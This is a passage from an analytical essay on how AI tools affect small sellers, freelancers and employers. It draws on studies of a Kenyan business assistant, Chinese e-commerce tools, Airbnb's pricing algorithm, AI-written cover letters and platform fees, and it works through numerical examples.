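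Owners with access to the assistant received an average of about 24 suggestions, far more than anyone could carry out. Low and high performers then made different kinds of changes. Among low performers, 39% of the control group mentioned discounts or advertising when describing recent changes to their business, and access to the assistant raised that share by about 12 percentage points. High performers were more likely to describe changes that suited their own business. One found a backup power source for blackouts, and another began renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

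A discount is easy to offer but can be expensive. Suppose a trader buys milk for 50 shillings a litre and sells 100 litres a day at 60, for a daily profit of 1,000 shillings. Cutting the price by 5% reduces the margin from 10 shillings a litre to 7, so the trader must sell 43% more milk to earn the same profit. The same advice to lower prices may therefore be sensible for a business with a large margin and harmful for one with a small margin.

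Otis and colleagues conclude that high performers were better at selecting and carrying out useful advice. This fits the evidence, but they came up with the explanation after seeing the results, and nobody assigned particular suggestions to owners at random. Money could also explain part of the difference. An owner who earns $15 a month may recognise that gaming accessories are a good idea but be unable to buy any, whereas anyone can put up a sign announcing lower prices. The comparison of questions and answers is also fairly coarse. The program's accuracy could plausibly have been as high as 58%, so the comparison would have missed small differences in how well the owners explained their problems.

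### A tool that does the work and a tool that gives advice

| | AI tools in China | AI assistant in Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| What it did | Produced listings, reported on the shop, suggested products and suppliers | Answered questions with several suggestions |
| What it knew about the business | The shop's records and data from the whole platform | What the owner typed |
| Who had it | Sellers who chose to adopt | A random half of the participants |
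| Average result | Sales 51.6% higher than matched non-adopters | No detectable change |
| Who gained most | The smallest firms, in percentage terms | Owners who were already doing well |

The results conflict less than the last row suggests. Barwick and colleagues grouped firms by size, while Otis and colleagues grouped them by performance among businesses that were nearly all very small. A new shop with few sales can have an excellent owner. Small firms may gain more than large ones, while the best-run small firms gain more than other small firms.

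The tools also left different amounts of work to the owner. An owner can see at once whether a generated product picture looks right and can replace a poor one in minutes. Advice on attracting customers comes as several plausible ideas, and the owner may need weeks to discover that one was bad. The Chinese system provided both content and advice, so the sales estimate alone can't show how much each contributed to the growth. A test could separate the two effects by offering some sellers only the content tools and others only the advice.

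Chinese sellers interviewed by the business magazine *Caijing* described a similar division. In *调查* ("Investigation"), Xin (2026) concludes that AI does cheap, repetitive tasks well but cannot yet do a seller's thinking. One children's clothing company replaced photographs of models with AI pictures in the second half of 2024 and saved over RMB 2 million in 2025. An executive at another clothing brand said that AI could guarantee pictures that scored about 60 out of 100 in 2025 and 80 in 2026, but that anything better still needed people.

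Shops with poor pictures therefore have the most to gain, but better pictures don't always bring a higher return. The cosmetics company Proya told *Caijing* that its AI-edited videos got about 2.4 times as many clicks per view as videos edited by people, but the share of clicks that led to a purchase was a third lower. The return on the money spent was about the same for both.

The Kenyan assistant used a model from 2023 and had no access to an owner's accounts unless the owner typed in the details. A current model with access to sales records could calculate whether a discount would be profitable before recommending it. Owners would then need less of the judgement that seems to have separated the two groups in Kenya, but those without savings still couldn't act on the more expensive suggestions.

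### When take-up matters more than the gain

A tool's effect on a group depends on how many people use it as well as how much it helps them. If non-users neither gain nor lose, the average gain across the whole group is the share of people who use the tool multiplied by the average gain per user. The figures below are invented.

| | Small sellers | Large sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly sales before | $1,000 | $10,000 |
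| Gain per user | 30% | 10% |
| Take-up | 20% | 70% |
| Average gain across the group | 6% | 7% |
| Average monthly sales after | $1,060 | $10,700 |

In percentage terms, the tool helps the small sellers who use it three times as much as the large sellers who use it. But only a fifth of small sellers use it, so the gap between small and large sellers still widens, even when measured as a ratio. To keep the ratio from growing, at least 23% of small sellers would have to use the tool, a third of the rate among large sellers. A new gap also opens among small sellers, as those who use the tool pull ahead of the rest.

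Judged only by the gain per user, this tool would look like an equaliser. Imas observes in *Who Uses AI (and How)?* that the controlled studies that find such an effect usually direct everyone to use AI and often train them to use it. Those studies therefore estimate what would happen if take-up were equal.

### Airbnb's pricing algorithm

Well before generative AI became common, Airbnb introduced Smart Pricing, a free tool that adjusts a property's nightly rate to demand. That calculation is difficult for an amateur host. An Airbnb manager told Tech Brew (2021) that the company also created the tool to address differences in earnings between white and Black hosts.

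Business-school researchers Zhang, Mehta, Singh and Srinivasan compared hosts in the United States who adopted the tool with those who did not, using data from July 2015 to August 2017. Before the tool was introduced, white hosts earned $12.16 a day more than Black hosts with equivalent properties. In an article for the Rotman School of Management, the researchers explain that the two groups charged similar prices, but Black hosts earned less because they had 20% fewer bookings.

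Hosts who adopted the pricing tool lowered their prices by 5.7% on average and earned 8.6% more, because the extra bookings outweighed the lower rate. Black hosts gained most, and among adopters the earnings gap between Black and white hosts fell by 71.3%, to $3.46 a day according to ShortTermRentalz, a trade publication. Both groups' prices fell by a similar amount, so the lower prices must have increased bookings more for Black hosts.

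But Black hosts were 41% less likely to adopt Smart Pricing, and the gap across all hosts grew from $12.16 to $14.30 a day. Many accounts of the study attribute this increase to low adoption. Tech Brew, for instance, reports that the tool did the opposite of what Airbnb intended because few Black hosts adopted it.

The published figures suggest that low take-up among Black hosts only partly explains why the gap grew. If adopters started with the same gap as everyone else, Black adopters gained $8.70 a day more than white adopters. Even with take-up 41% lower, Black hosts as a whole would have gained more on average than white hosts, unless white adopters gained more than about $12.50 a day. A gain that large would be an 8.6% increase only if white adopters had earned around $145 a day beforehand, counting nights when the property was empty, or more than $50,000 a year. Most hosts probably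 earned less, in which case low take-up would have made the gap shrink less than it could have, but would not have made it grow.

Something else probably widened the gap. Adopters had cut their prices and may have drawn guests away from hosts who had not adopted the tool, a group that included a larger share of the Black hosts. The gap may also have been growing for reasons unrelated to the tool. And since hosts chose whether to adopt, adopters may have differed from other hosts in ways the data don't show, as in the Chinese study.

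Wider use of the algorithm would not necessarily have given Black hosts the best prices. It did not take race into account, so it recommended similar prices for similar properties even though guests responded differently to Black and white hosts. INFORMS's *New Research Finds Algorithm Meant to Eliminate Racial Disparities in Airbnb Revenue* (2021), a release from the journal's publisher, therefore recommends including racial factors in the algorithm. This might raise Black hosts' earnings, but largely by having them charge less than white hosts for an equivalent room, and it would not change guests' behaviour.

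The results in Kenya were the reverse of those at Airbnb. Nearly all the Kenyan owners used the assistant, with no clear difference between high and low performers, but the stronger businesses pulled ahead because they gained more from it. Offering a free tool in an app that people already have can close the gap in use without making outcomes more equal.

### Who uses AI now

Before ChatGPT, large firms used AI more than small ones, according to US Census Bureau surveys for 2017 and 2018. Dinlersoz cites these surveys in *Is AI Use Increasing Among Small Businesses?* and suggests that generative AI may be changing this pattern. Small firms had also been slower to adopt simpler tools. Bar-Gill, Brynjolfsson and Hak (2023), in *Helping Small Businesses become more Data-Driven*, say this was true of software that analyses sales data, which they tested with small sellers on eBay.

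In the Marketplace Pulse survey, 83.4% of online sellers used AI somewhere in their business. Sellers with less than $500,000 in annual revenue used it for 2.4 purposes on average, and those with more than $5 million used it for 3.7. Yet the share who had seen no measurable result, about a quarter overall, hardly varied with revenue.

Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that better-performing American firms use AI in more parts of their business. As with the Chinese sellers, success may be the cause or the result of wider AI use. *Caijing*'s *AI全面入局618* (2026), an article on this June's main Chinese shopping festival, is more pessimistic about small sellers than Barwick and colleagues are. It argues that AI is helping leading brands pull further ahead while small sellers struggle to attract visitors. Its evidence is mostly interviews and brands'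 own sales figures, which can't separate the effect of AI from that of a brand's fame or advertising budget.

Measured gaps in AI adoption depend heavily on what researchers count. JPMorganChase tracked payments by 4.6 million small American firms for more than 500 AI tools between 2019 and 2025. The data reliably show who pays for AI, but they leave out free tools and AI features inside other software. A seller who writes listings with a free chatbot, or with an AI feature included in a shop-management subscription, would look like a non-user. If the smallest firms rely most on such tools, payment records exaggerate how far behind they are.

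Women and people with lower incomes are not always less likely to use AI tools. Women were more likely than men to adopt the AI assistant on the Chinese travel site Ctrip. In Kenya, owners with weaker businesses were at least as likely to try an AI assistant as those with stronger ones. Otis and colleagues detected no difference in its effect between men and women, or between people who had often used ChatGPT and those who had not. But the Kenyan owners had all answered an online advertisement and completed three surveys, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than other owners with similar incomes.

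A business can also have access to an AI tool without knowing what to do with it. The Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard describes an experiment in which 515 fast-growing startups all received AI credits and technical training. A randomly chosen group also received case studies of how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, and Nordqvist reports that startups given such examples found more uses for the technology. A large company can pay someone to look for those uses, but the owner of a small shop has to find them after the day's work, so practical examples may help small sellers more than a lower fee would.

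## Job applications and bids on hiring platforms

A better translation helps one shopper find the right zip without making it harder for the next. On a hiring platform, making applications easier to write can make hiring harder, because employers judge applicants by what they write. A web developer's cover letter lists past projects and shows that the developer has read the job post and understood the task. AI can help the developer describe the projects clearly, but it can also make a developer who barely looked at the post seem attentive. Once every applicant seems attentive, the employer can't tell who read the post carefully.

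Economists use the word *signal* for an action that takes effort or money and reveals a hidden quality. Michael Spence's 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* explains when employers can rely on one. If studying is easier for productive workers than for others, a degree is evidence of productivity even when the course taught nothing useful. Without that difference, as when everyone can get a degree easily, a degree would reveal nothing about productivity.

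### When anyone can send a tailored letter

Suppose ten freelancers apply for a coding job that pays $100. Five are able and would do work worth $160 to the employer. The other five are less able and would do work worth $110. An able freelancer needs $2 worth of time to write a letter tailored to the job. A less able one would need $20 worth, mostly to work out what the job involves.

Only the able freelancers write tailored letters. Each has a one-in-five chance of the job, worth $20 on average, and gains $18 after the cost of the letter. A less able freelancer who also wrote one would have a one-in-six chance, worth about $17, which is less than the letter would cost them. The employer can therefore trust the letters, always hires an able freelancer and gains $60.

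AI then writes a tailored letter for anyone at no cost. The employer receives ten equally good letters, although the freelancers' work still differs in quality, and picks one at random. Each freelancer's chance is therefore worth $10. The able freelancers each lose $8 and the less able each gain $10. The employer's average gain falls from $60 to $35.

Help with writing can also be harmless to employers. Suppose AI only corrects English, and one of the five able freelancers writes it so badly that employers can't tell what work that person has done. Corrections raise that freelancer's chance of being hired from zero to one in five. The other four see their chances fall from one in four to one in five, but the employer still hires someone able.

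In both cases, the help gets people hired who otherwise would not have been. The cases differ in how satisfied employers are afterwards, which researchers can check.

### Clearer résumés

*Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers’ resumes increases hires* (Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on a large, unnamed hiring platform. An earlier version by the same researchers (van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton, 2023) describes the experiment in detail. It included all 480,948 people who began signing up as workers between 8 June and 14 July 2021. A random half got software that checked their profile, which serves as a résumé on the platform, as they typed. The software underlined mistakes and suggested clearer wording but could not write text of its own.

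About 195,000 of these people completed a profile and got the platform's approval. Within a month, employers hired 3.1% of those without the software and 3.3% of those with it, a relative gain of 8% (95% range 3% to 13%). Both groups applied for the same number of jobs and asked for the same pay, so the difference must come from how employers reacted to the profiles.

Hired workers who had the software also earned about 10% more per hour. According to van Inwegen and colleagues' July 2023 draft, the difference disappears after accounting for the rate workers first asked for, so employers were hiring people who charged more rather than paying the same people more.

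Employers were just as satisfied afterwards with workers who had used the software, giving them an average private rating of 8.84 out of ten, compared with 8.835 for the others. They were also equally likely to rehire workers from both groups. Wiles and colleagues conclude that better writing helped employers recognise ability that was already there.

The ratings are weaker evidence for this than they look. Only about one in 14 of the hired workers who had the software owed the job to it. Those extra hires could have scored almost two points lower than everyone else without clearly lowering the average. The experiment therefore rules out that they did far worse than the other hires, but not that they did moderately worse.

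The effect on hiring is surprisingly large for such a small change in the text. Profiles averaged 70 words, and the software removed about one misspelling for every 16 profiles. It removed more errors in grammar and commonly confused words, which may matter more to readers. The true effect on hiring may also be near the bottom of the estimated range.

Over 80% of the workers came from countries where English is not the main language. Their spelling improved, while the spelling of workers in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia did not. Yet the non-native speakers did not catch up in hiring. Their chance of finding work rose from 2.6% to 2.9%, while native speakers' chance rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. The relative gains are similar, and the difference between the absolute gains could easily be due to chance.

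van Inwegen and colleagues also describe a model in which easier writing hurts less able workers. Able workers can prove their ability with a good résumé, but less able workers have nothing to prove. As more able workers write good résumés, employers expect less of everyone who hasn't, and pay them less. This is the reverse of the example with AI-written letters, where the less able gained.

### What happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com

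A tool that writes the whole text is a bigger threat to the signal. In April 2023, the hiring platform Freelancer.com added a button that generates a cover letter from the job post and the worker's profile. Employers there receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, one researcher told Tuck School of Business for *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, so they have good reason to want a quick way to sort applicants.

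In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 small coding jobs on the site between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score cover letters from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each was tailored to the job. Letters copied from a worker's earlier application lost their points for tailoring. Letters averaged 5.2 before ChatGPT's release, and those written with the site's tool in 2024 averaged 11.9.

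Before ChatGPT, a worker whose letter scored one standard deviation higher was as likely to get the job as one who asked for $26 less. That is a large premium for jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, especially since workers spent an average of only a minute and a half on each application. By the spring and summer of 2024, the premium had fallen to $15.

Employers had good reason to pay less attention to the letters. Before ChatGPT, workers with better-tailored letters were more likely to finish the job and get five stars, but by 2024 that link had disappeared. The time a worker spent on the application still predicted good work, but employers couldn't see that time and could no longer infer it from the letter.

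Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the months around the tool's launch, using 5.8 million applications for web development and internet marketing jobs. Only workers on the more expensive membership plans could use the tool, so the researchers compared them with everyone else. Access made letters more tailored, and weaker writers improved most. Employers may also have become about 5% more likely to contact workers with access, but this result does not hold up under stricter checks.

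Across the whole market, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the platform launched its writing tool. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it. Workers who still tailored their letters by hand lost part of the reward for doing so, because employers couldn't reliably tell which letters those were. The researchers could see only who used the platform's own tool, so some of the letters counted as written without it may have come from ChatGPT.

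Most workers put little effort into the AI letters and submitted over three-quarters of them within a minute. Stronger writers spent longer editing. The same worker was more likely to get an offer after editing for longer, but this may be because people spend more time on applications for jobs that suit them.

### Which workers would lose

These records show that employers came to rely less on letters. They do not directly show whether employers hired worse workers as a result, because nobody can observe the ability of rejected applicants. Galdin and Silbert therefore modeled the pre-ChatGPT market, inferring ability from workers' prices and the time those workers spent on applications. They then simulated the same market with letters that revealed nothing.

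In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The effect also depends on how much a worker has to give up to do the job, such as other work.

| Change in the chance of getting hired | Cheapest fifth | Most expensive fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −15% | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% | +39% |

Able workers tend to have higher costs, so they can't easily win jobs by cutting their prices. Before AI, a good letter could persuade an employer that they were worth the extra money. Without that signal, employers choose cheaper workers more often, and average pay for a job falls by 5%. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market. Employers gain by less than 1%, because lower pay makes up for worse work. It did not in the example with ten freelancers, where the employer lost.

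These percentages describe a more extreme case than Freelancer.com in 2024, where employers still gave letters some weight. The simulation also assumes that AI changes only the applications. If AI also helps less able coders do the job, as it helped weaker professional writers, employers lose less by hiring one of them.

The evidence that pay fell is mixed. Cui and colleagues found no change in pay, the share of jobs filled or the share completed in the five months after the tool's launch, but only 17% of applications used it. In Galdin and Silbert's data, which cover a longer period, the average winning price fell from $113 to $108, close to the simulated drop. Applications per job also more than doubled over that period, which alone could have lowered prices.

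### Job posts that take no effort

A detailed job post used to take time to write, so workers could take it as a sign that the employer seriously intended to hire. In *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency*, Wiles and Horton (2025) describe a mid-2023 experiment that offered a random group of employers on a large hiring platform an AI-written first draft of their job post. These employers were 19% more likely to publish a post and spent 44% less time writing, but they did not hire more workers. The additional posts came from employers who were less committed to hiring, and the AI drafts were more generic.

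*More, but Worse* (Wiles and Horton, 2024), an earlier draft of the study, has slightly different figures. Employers with AI were 20% more likely to publish a post. Each post attracted 5% more applications but was 18% less likely to lead to a hire. Suppose that, without AI, employers publish 100 posts, receive 1,000 applications and hire 40 people. With AI, they publish 120 posts, receive 1,260 applications and hire 39. The extra effort falls on workers, who write 260 more applications for practically the same number of jobs.

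Wiles and Horton estimate that, per post, workers lost six times the value of the time employers saved. Workers had no easy way to avoid the bad posts. Wiles told MIT Sloan that the AI-drafted posts were all about the same length, and that the ones employers had spent the least time on attracted more applicants.

Wasted applications can hurt some workers more than others. On Freelancer.com in 2023, free members could apply for six jobs a month, while those who paid $8.95 could apply for 100. One application to an employer who never meant to hire therefore used up a sixth of a free member's monthly limit.

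Wiles suggests that employers could pay a small fee, perhaps 10 cents or a dollar. This would restore the kind of cost difference Spence described. An employer who needs a website won't mind paying a dollar, but one who is only curious might. A similar fee for applicants would work less well, because a dollar matters more to a poor worker than to a rich one, regardless of how much each wants the job.

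### One applicant or all of them

The résumé experiment found that help with writing benefits applicants, while the Freelancer.com studies found that good writing lost much of its value. The two results are compatible because the benefit depends on how many other applicants have the same help.

Suppose only one of the ten freelancers in the example has AI. A less able freelancer could use it to send a sixth tailored letter at no cost and gain about $17 on average. An able freelancer would save the $2 cost of writing the letter. An experiment that gave AI to one freelancer at a time would therefore show that everyone who got it gained, even though the able freelancers each lose $8 when all ten have it.

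In the résumé experiment, half of all newcomers had the software, but they competed mainly with established workers who had written their profiles without it. Van Inwegen and colleagues say their study can't measure how many jobs these newcomers took from others.

The tools also did different things. The software of 2021 improved the clarity of profiles, which a worker writes once for all jobs. It didn't tailor letters to each job, because an applicant still had to read each post to write a good one. Employers valued tailoring more than clarity. When Galdin and Silbert scored tailoring separately, a one-standard-deviation improvement was worth $27 to employers before ChatGPT, compared with $7 for the same improvement in everything else they scored, including clear English, a professional tone and evidence of relevant skills.

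*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) reports experiments with job applications and start-up pitches. When applicants and founders could use ChatGPT, employers and investors became 4% to 9% less accurate at picking out the good ones. But they became more accurate at judging people from non-English-speaking countries, probably because ChatGPT removed a language barrier that had hidden those people's ability.

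In Cowgill and colleagues' model, AI's effect on hiring depends on whether it improves the applications of experts or non-experts more. If it helps non-experts more, their applications look more like those of experts, so able applicants can find it harder to prove themselves and employers make more mistakes. If it helps experts more, their applications stand out more and employers make fewer mistakes.

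AI may not help even the applicants whose cover letters it improves most. In the field experiments in *Labor market signals* (2026), language models improved weaker applicants' letters most, but those applicants did not get more interviews as a result. The models mainly improved the standard parts of the letter, which influence recruiters less. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI valued good letters written by people more highly, but this helps skilled writers only if recruiters can recognise those letters.

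### What employers use instead

Employers on Freelancer.com began to rely more on workers' track records. In Galdin and Silbert's data, a reputation score one standard deviation higher was worth as much to employers as a $28 lower price before ChatGPT and a $46 lower price in 2024. Cui and colleagues found that the link between reputation and getting a reply from the employer became 22% stronger after the AI tool's launch. The link between reputation and the final offer did not change detectably, so employers seem to have used reputation mainly to decide whom to contact.

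Reviews can protect employers while hurting able newcomers. Suppose two of the five able freelancers in the example have good reviews and nobody else has any. If AI writes all the letters, the employer can ignore them and choose between those two.

| Average gain per job | Able, with reviews | Able newcomer | Less able | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer can trust the letters | $18 | $18 | $0 | $60 |
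| AI letters, no reviews to go by | $10 | $10 | $10 | $35 |
| AI letters, employer relies on reviews | $50 | $0 | $0 | $60 |

The employer does as well as before AI, and the less able applicants gain nothing. The three able newcomers no longer get work, because a good letter was their only way to compete with people who had reviews. In a real market, some newcomers would still get work by asking for less money or applying for jobs that established workers don't want.

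It is unclear whether this is happening on Freelancer.com, and Cui and colleagues mention it only as a possibility. In Galdin and Silbert's data, people who had never been hired on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. Their share of the applications that employers seem to have looked at rose from 8% to 15%, so employers did not start to overlook newcomers altogether. But employers do not hire everyone whose application they look at, and the average application's chance of success fell by more than half.

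Galdin and Silbert suggest that employers could offer more short trial jobs and learn about workers from how they perform. This would suit newcomers better than relying on reviews, provided they can afford low pay at first, which is easier for those with savings than for those who need the money for rent. In the model, more than a quarter of workers would in effect pay to get a job, probably because a first review leads to later work.

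Tests are another option, since a newcomer can take one without having any reviews. Standardised information has also helped workers from developing countries in the past. But an unsupervised test has the same weakness as a cover letter if AI can answer the questions.

Employers can also leave more of the selection to AI, but some applicants may stay away. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* describes a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, some of whom were told that AI would match them with employers. Their participation rate was about a quarter lower than that of jobseekers who were told that people would do the matching or were told nothing about it. If able newcomers are among those who stay away, a more accurate AI won't help employers find them.

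Knowledge at Wharton's *AI Is Killing the Cover Letter* points out that applicants also used letters to show how interested they were in a particular job. None of these substitutes fully does that. A good review doesn't reveal interest, but a limit on applications can, because a freelancer who may apply for only six jobs this month will probably choose six that they want.

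## From gains per user to inequality across a market

A freelancer gains from AI when no other applicant has it, but may lose once every rival has it too. Shops on a retail site compete for orders much as freelancers compete for jobs, so an experiment that gives a tool to only some shops can mislead about what would happen if every shop had it.

Suppose 100 shops sell zips on a site and each gets 10 orders a week. The site gives a random half of them an AI tool that improves their listings, and those shops then get 22% more orders than the rest. The last two rows below show two ways this could happen.

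| | Orders per shop with the tool | Orders per shop without it | Difference | All orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the tool | – | 10 | – | 1,000 |
| The tool takes orders from other shops | 11 | 9 | 22% | 1,000 |
| The tool brings in new orders | 12.2 | 10 | 22% | 1,110 |

If the tool only moves orders from one shop to another, each shop goes back to 10 orders a week once they all have it. If it brings in new orders, each shop gets about 12. The experiment gives the same result in both cases because it only compares the shops with each other.

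Randomising shoppers instead of shops avoids part of the problem. In the cross-border retailer's search experiment, if a refined query led a shopper to buy from a small shop instead of a large one, the results would include both the small shop's gain and the large shop's loss. But these shoppers were still buying in a market whose prices, rankings and advertisements had developed around the old search engine.

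### What a small experiment leaves out

Fang and colleagues estimate that each of the retailer's experiments reached less than 3% of the platform's active shoppers. The estimate is rough because it counts only people who bought something and relies partly on public figures. So few people can hardly change what everyone else sees, which makes the comparison with the control group more reliable. But it also means the experiments cannot show what happens when everyone has the tools.

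Search rankings, for instance, may change, because many search engines move a product up when more people click on it or buy it. If refined queries sent every Polish shopper with a broken jacket to the right zip, that zip might also rise in the results for shoppers who search in English. A few extra clicks during a nine-day test would probably not have that effect.

Sellers may also change their prices, sometimes upwards. In Guo and colleagues' model of AI shopping assistants, better access to products can weaken competition. Suppose a shop sells a coat to ten people who would pay $100 and ten who would pay $60. Ignoring costs, it earns $1,200 by charging everyone $60 and only $1,000 by charging $100, so it charges $60. An assistant then shows the second group a cheaper coat from another site, and the shop would have to cut its price to $45 to keep them. That would bring in only $900, so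 the shop gives up on those customers and raises its price to $100. The assistant has helped the second group but made the shop's coat more expensive for the first. In the model, assistants can raise or lower prices depending on which products the platform sells.

Fang and colleagues found no significant change in the same shoppers' other purchases on the platform, either outside search or, in the description experiment, among products that were not part of the test. They could not publish the detailed results because the data were commercially sensitive, so readers cannot judge how large a loss the comparison might have missed. The comparison also left out purchases made later or on other sites.

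### From percentage gains to market shares

Even if nothing else in the market changed, a larger percentage gain for small sellers would not reveal how much of the market had moved to them. That also depends on how much each group sold before. If small sellers have a share *s* of all sales and gain a fraction *g*, while large sellers gain *h*, the small sellers' new share is

*s*(1 + *g*) / [*s*(1 + *g*) + (1 − *s*)(1 + *h*)].

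In the search experiment, sales rose by 5.19% for shops with fewer than three sub-accounts and by 0.24% for larger ones. Fang and colleagues also report the gains per shopper, which were 6.24 cents for the small shops and 0.238 cents for the large ones. Dividing these amounts by the percentage gains shows that the control group spent about $1.20 per shopper at small shops and $0.99 at large ones. With the tool, spending was about $1.26 and $0.99, so the small shops' share rose from about 54.8% to 56.0%.

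The 0.24% figure is rounded, so the starting share is slightly uncertain. If average spending across all shops, about $2.21, is used instead, the share rises from 54.4% to 55.6%. The increase is 1.2 percentage points either way.

A five-percentage-point gap in growth changes the market share so little because the change is roughly *s*(1 − *s*)(*g* − *h*), where *s* is the share and *g* and *h* are the two gains. Since *s*(1 − *s*) is never more than a quarter, the share changes by at most about a quarter of the difference between the gains.

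The result also depends on which sellers count as small. The table shows the calculation for each of the study's three definitions. The last column gives an approximate 95% range, which assumes that the errors in the two groups' estimates are independent.

| How the study divides sellers | Gain, smaller or newer | Gain, larger or older | Share of smaller or newer sellers | Range for the change, in points |
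|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sub-accounts | 5.19% | 0.24% | 54.8% to 56.0% | −0.1 to +2.5 |
| Years on the platform | 5.38% | 0.62% | 48.8% to 49.9% | −0.2 to +2.5 |
| Annual sales | 3.68% | 2.18% | 50.0% to 50.4% | −1.0 to +1.7 |

All three ranges include zero. The three rows divide the same purchases in different ways, so they are not independent evidence. Dividing sellers by annual sales comes closest to what most people mean by small and large businesses, and it shows the smallest shift. The share in that row starts at almost exactly half because the researchers set the cutoff so that the smaller sellers together made half of annual sales.

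The shift also applies only to people shopping in Arabic, Japanese or Polish. If those shoppers accounted for a tenth of the platform's sales, a 1.2-point shift among them would move small shops' platform-wide share by 0.12 points. A few small shops with good products could also have taken the entire gain, so the group's share does not show how a typical small shop is doing.

### A growing market and a more equal one

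Barwick and colleagues' data on the Chinese platform's AI tools cover more than a year after launch, so they could observe a wider adjustment. They compared product categories by how poor information had been before launch. Where it had been poorest, existing firms sold more, new firms entered and sellers introduced more new products. The researchers conclude that AI expanded markets rather than just moving sales from non-adopters to adopters.

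The rise in existing firms' total sales is the most useful part of this evidence, because it would not have happened if adopters had only taken customers from the firms around them. But a comparison between categories cannot fully show that the whole market grew. A shopper who finds an unusual lamp more easily may buy fewer phone cases, or may previously have bought the lamp on a rival site.

A market can also grow while adopters take some sales from other firms. If firms with a fifth of a category's sales adopt the tools and grow by 51.6%, the study's average, the category should grow by about 10% if other firms lose no sales. Growth of only 4% would mean that more than half of the adopters' gain had come from other firms. The same check would work for any tool whose operator knows the sales of both users and non-users.

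Inequality is harder to interpret when new sellers enter a market. Suppose ten shops each sell 100 items a month. AI makes it easier to open a shop, so ten newcomers arrive and sell 10 items each, while the original shops now sell 102 each. Everyone is at least as well off as before. But the top half of shops' share of sales has risen from 50% to 91%, so a statistic that counts every shop equally shows a sharp rise in inequality. Measured inequality can also fall when small shops close, because the remaining shops may be closer in size.

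AI that firms build for themselves seems to have favoured large companies. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a 2024 study by Babina and colleagues found that American firms that invested more in AI grew faster and developed more new products. The gains went mostly to larger firms, and in industries with more AI investment, a few firms came to hold a larger share of sales.

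Fixed costs offer a simple explanation. Suppose an AI system costs $1 million a year and raises sales by 5%, and a fifth of the extra sales is profit. A firm needs $100 million in annual sales to cover the cost. If a platform offers a tool with the same benefit for $14 a month (the price in China), a firm needs only $16,800 in annual sales.

Firms may also have to get through a difficult period before they benefit from AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied AI in American manufacturing using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. Productivity and profitability fell at first and improved later, with the early losses concentrated among older businesses. Firms lost less if they had a growth-focused strategy or could draw on experience elsewhere in the company. A small firm with a single site has no other sites to learn from, and it may run out of money before the gains arrive.

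An August 2026 paper by Babina and colleagues, summarised by the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, examines productivity from 2018 to 2024. Firms whose share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster had 6.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over those six years. This may be because successful firms find it easier to hire AI specialists, but if the hiring caused the growth, firms that cannot afford specialists missed out.

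Shared tools remove much of this advantage among sellers, but they make sellers depend on whoever supplies the tools. A shop that cancels its subscription cannot take the platform's data on millions of shoppers to a rival site.

### What the operator can take back

The Chinese platform's fee of RMB 99 a month may be the smaller part of what it earns from its AI tools. A shop that sold RMB 20,000 a month and grew by 51.6% would sell RMB 10,320 more each month. If the platform took a 5% commission, it would earn another RMB 516 a month from that shop, over five times the fee. A platform that earns commission can therefore profit from a cheap tool. It could also raise the fee once sellers have built their work around the tool.

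Advertising can transfer more of the gain to the platform's operator. Suppose 2% of the people who click on a zip seller's advertisement buy something, and each sale brings in $10 before advertising costs, so a click is worth 20 cents to the seller. If two similar sellers compete for the top position in an auction, the price of a click rises to about 20 cents and the operator gets nearly all of that value.

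An AI tool then raises the conversion rate to 2.5%, which makes a click worth 25 cents. If only one seller has the tool, that seller can win the click for just over 20 cents and keep almost 5 cents. If both have it, the price rises to 25 cents and the operator collects the whole gain. An experiment that gave the tool to one seller would therefore find a gain that disappears when both have it, even though the tool raises both sellers' conversion rates equally.

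In practice, sellers differ, and some get most of their customers without advertising, so the operator is unlikely to recover everything. None of the studies of AI tools for sellers tracked what sellers later spent on fees and advertising, so it is unknown how much the operators recovered.

Marstaller (2026), in *Recommendation Design, Pricing, and Regulation*, models a platform that chooses its commission and ranks products by price and how well they suit the shopper. A ranking that strongly favours low prices makes sellers compete harder, and the platform can then keep more of what buyers and sellers gain from trading. If a regulator responds by capping the commission rate, the platform in the model may give low prices less weight in its ranking, so shoppers benefit less from the cap than the regulator intended.

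Capping a fixed fee per sale can work better. A platform that takes 10% of the price earns more from a $30 zip than from a $20 one, but one that takes $1 per order benefits from getting as many orders as possible, whatever their price. This result is theoretical, but it gives regulators a reason to monitor rankings as well as fees.

### When software does the shopping

Shopping agents, which choose the product themselves, could change who sells what more than any of these tools. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues studied those choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) by building a mock online shop. It displayed eight products in two rows of four, and the agent had to pick a good one for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels.

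The agents often favoured a few products. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it about 25% of the time. Some brands of stapler were never picked. If 30% of a brand's customers handed their shopping to an agent that never picked the brand, the brand would lose 30% of its sales, however well its staplers suited those customers.

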